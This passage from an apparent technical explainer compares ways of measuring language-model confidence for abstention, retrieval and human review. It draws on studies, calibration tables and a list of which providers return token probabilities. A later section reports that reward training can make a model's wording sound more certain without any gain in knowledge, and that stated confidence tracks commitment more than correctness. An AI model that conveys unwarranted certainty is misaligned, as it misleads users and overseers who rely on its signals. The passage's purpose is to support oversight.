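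| AUROC | Right answers discarded, published estimate | Right answers discarded, errors at 5% of answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 11% |

The published figures are therefore too optimistic for a user who needs 95% of the displayed answers to be right. The number of answers discarded also depends on the starting error rate, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time would have to discard far fewer.

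Yona, Geva and Matias propose hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. Hedging keeps the information available, but readers in a study by Zhou and colleagues relied on hedged answers only 10% of the time, so a hedge may often have nearly the same effect as abstaining.

### Whether models abstain when their confidence is low

A developer could also let the model decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options each. They later asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

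| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| With the option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. Under the threshold rule, this policy scores higher than both answering everything and answering nothing only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the credit for a right one.

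GPT-4o's temperature-scaled token probability from the first round predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. The model abstained half the time at a probability of about 77%, which would imply a penalty of 3.3 for a wrong answer. But the switch was gradual, so the model often answered below that level and abstained above it. A fixed cut-off on the token probability would probably have worked better. With an AUROC of 0.80 and the same bell curves as before, the model would be about 86% accurate if it answered the same share of questions.

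To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although the model answered nearly three times as many. The internal signal strongly affected whether Gemma answered, but did little to limit its answers to questions it would get right.

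The causal evidence is weakened because the researchers defined high confidence partly by a low probability for the abstention option. The added signal may therefore have worked partly by lowering that probability directly.

The researchers also wrote thresholds into the prompt, telling models to answer if their confidence was above T% and otherwise ask an "oracle" model for help. GPT-4o responded to the threshold, but Gemma, given the same prompt, abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well. Software that applies the threshold outside the model avoids this problem.

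### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran's later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence predicts. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about a second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

The study used AUROC to measure how well each confidence channel predicted correctness and how well it predicted the decision to commit. The main results cover all eight combinations of four non-reasoning models and two benchmarks. In all eight, stated confidence in ten labelled classes predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by between 0.05 and 0.26. Temperature-scaled token probabilities predicted the two about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. They also predicted correctness better than stated confidence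 did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.53–0.65.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even without a separate signal for commitment. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below 0.7, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

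This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something besides an estimate of correctness. It also suggests that a developer who already has token probabilities from a non-reasoning model gains little by also asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

The result is less clear for reasoning models. Stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But token probabilities were available for only seven of these combinations, and in four of the seven, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Token probability is a poor standard for judging stated confidence after reasoning.

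### Retrieval and human review

Confidence can also determine which questions get extra computation. Xie and colleagues retrieved supporting text only when a model's P(True) for its own answer was low. On TriviaQA, retrieving for 58% of the questions achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving for all of them. Choosing the same number of questions at random would be expected to achieve about 58% of that gain. Retrieval is an easier case than abstention, because an unnecessary retrieval usually wastes only some time and computation.

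A review team usually has a fixed capacity, so it can check the least confident answers first without calibrated scores. Suppose a model is wrong 25% of the time and the team can check 20% of its answers. On the bell-curve assumption, the team would review 38% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.71 and 54% at 0.85, compared with 20% if it chose answers at random.

Agents can also ask for help themselves. HiL-Bench, a benchmark run by Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice missing information and ask suitable questions. The top listed score is 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra has 65.3. These scores don't measure confidence directly, since an agent could ask about an ambiguous task and still be overconfident about its facts.

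### Which providers return token probabilities

The leading closed models mostly don't return the probabilities that worked well in the non-reasoning tests.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| Claude | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes, when run on one's own hardware |

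According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds that both GPT-6.2 models reject that setting. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Google dropped support intentionally. Access can also end overnight without notice, as users report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* Even a model that returns probabilities may not do so when its reply must follow a fixed data structure, as many classification systems require. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got none in that case.

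Providers also restrict sampling. OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature when reasoning is on. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, says that requests for token probabilities are ignored and that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Developers can still measure sampling agreement on these models, but only at the provider's temperature.

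### Calibration of leading models

Developers rarely report calibration, so the main public figures for leading models come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which uses 2,500 very difficult questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is never smaller than ECE with the same bins.

A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus this error, so the table includes that sum. The model names come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the scores are those on the board in December 2026.

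| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second most accurate entry | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Calibration error roughly halves from Nova Pro to the leading entry, but the last column doesn't fall with it, so most of the improvement could come from better answers rather than lower stated confidence. The second entry, by contrast, has almost the same accuracy as Gemini but an error of 20 instead of 51, so its stated confidence must be much lower on average. Less accurate models can also have low error; one entry with an accuracy of 20.3% has an error of 34.

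These figures probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some reference answers may also be wrong. A FutureHouse investigation, cited in Wikipedia's article, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. In September 2026 the organizers released a new version of HLE-Rolling that corrects such errors and replaces some easy questions.

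Wu and colleagues measured ECEs for stated confidence ranging from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA, but none of their twelve models belongs to the current leading generation. Scale's overview of its newer leaderboard, HLE Diamond, lists scores of up to 60.6 but no calibration errors.

### Choosing a channel for oversight

Stated confidence and hedges require the fewest queries to a closed model. Where the provider withholds token probabilities, sampling agreement and P(True) both require repeated queries. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence and hedges are also all that most users and automated agents see.

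Token probabilities, sampling agreement and stated confidence are all hard to apply to long answers. A single confidence score, for example, can't show which of twenty claims is doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by checking each claim separately, which takes a lot of computation.

Using a score as a probability, or applying a fixed threshold to it, requires labelled questions, whether the score comes from token probabilities, sampling agreement or stated confidence. Sorting answers by score for human review doesn't require labels, but without them nobody can tell whether the order is better than a random one.

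A model update can make a fitted threshold unsuitable. In Dai and Wang's test, the most common confidence rating was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for Llama 4 Maverick, so a threshold of 92 would accept answers with GPT-5.2's usual rating and reject those with Llama 4 Maverick's. Sampling agreement does not cluster at habitual values like these, but it rises if the new version gives less varied answers. The safest course is to rerun the same set of labelled questions after every update.

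Training that rewards confident-sounding answers affects a model's wording most directly, because the people or models grading the answers read it. The wording can then become more certain without any change in what the model knows. Such training can also affect token probabilities and sampling agreement, because rewarding one answer concentrates probability on it. Xie and colleagues found that two common reward-based methods, GRPO and DPO, made token-based confidence less reliable in Qwen3-4B. Further supervised training on the test tasks lowered its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. An overseer who can't see how a model was trained should therefore not assume that any of the three measures is unaffected.

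| Situation | Channel the evidence favours | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers or labels from an open-weight model without reasoning | Token probability, rescaled on labelled questions | Needs refitting when the prompt or model changes |
| Short answers from a closed model, with one call per question | Stated number with a fitted threshold | Many tied values, and it may follow commitment more than correctness |
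| Mathematics or science with a reasoning model | Agreement between two samples, mixed with stated confidence | Doubles the cost and can miss repeated mistakes |
| Long text with many factual claims | Agreement on separate questions about each claim | Very expensive, and blind to errors the model has learned |
| Answer given after a user has pushed back | P(True) | Evidence mainly from one small model |
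| Reading a chat answer without any tools | Whether the answer contains a hedge at all | A missing hedge says little |
| A single mistake would be very costly | No channel alone: an outside source or a person should check every answer | Cost, and the reviewer's own errors |
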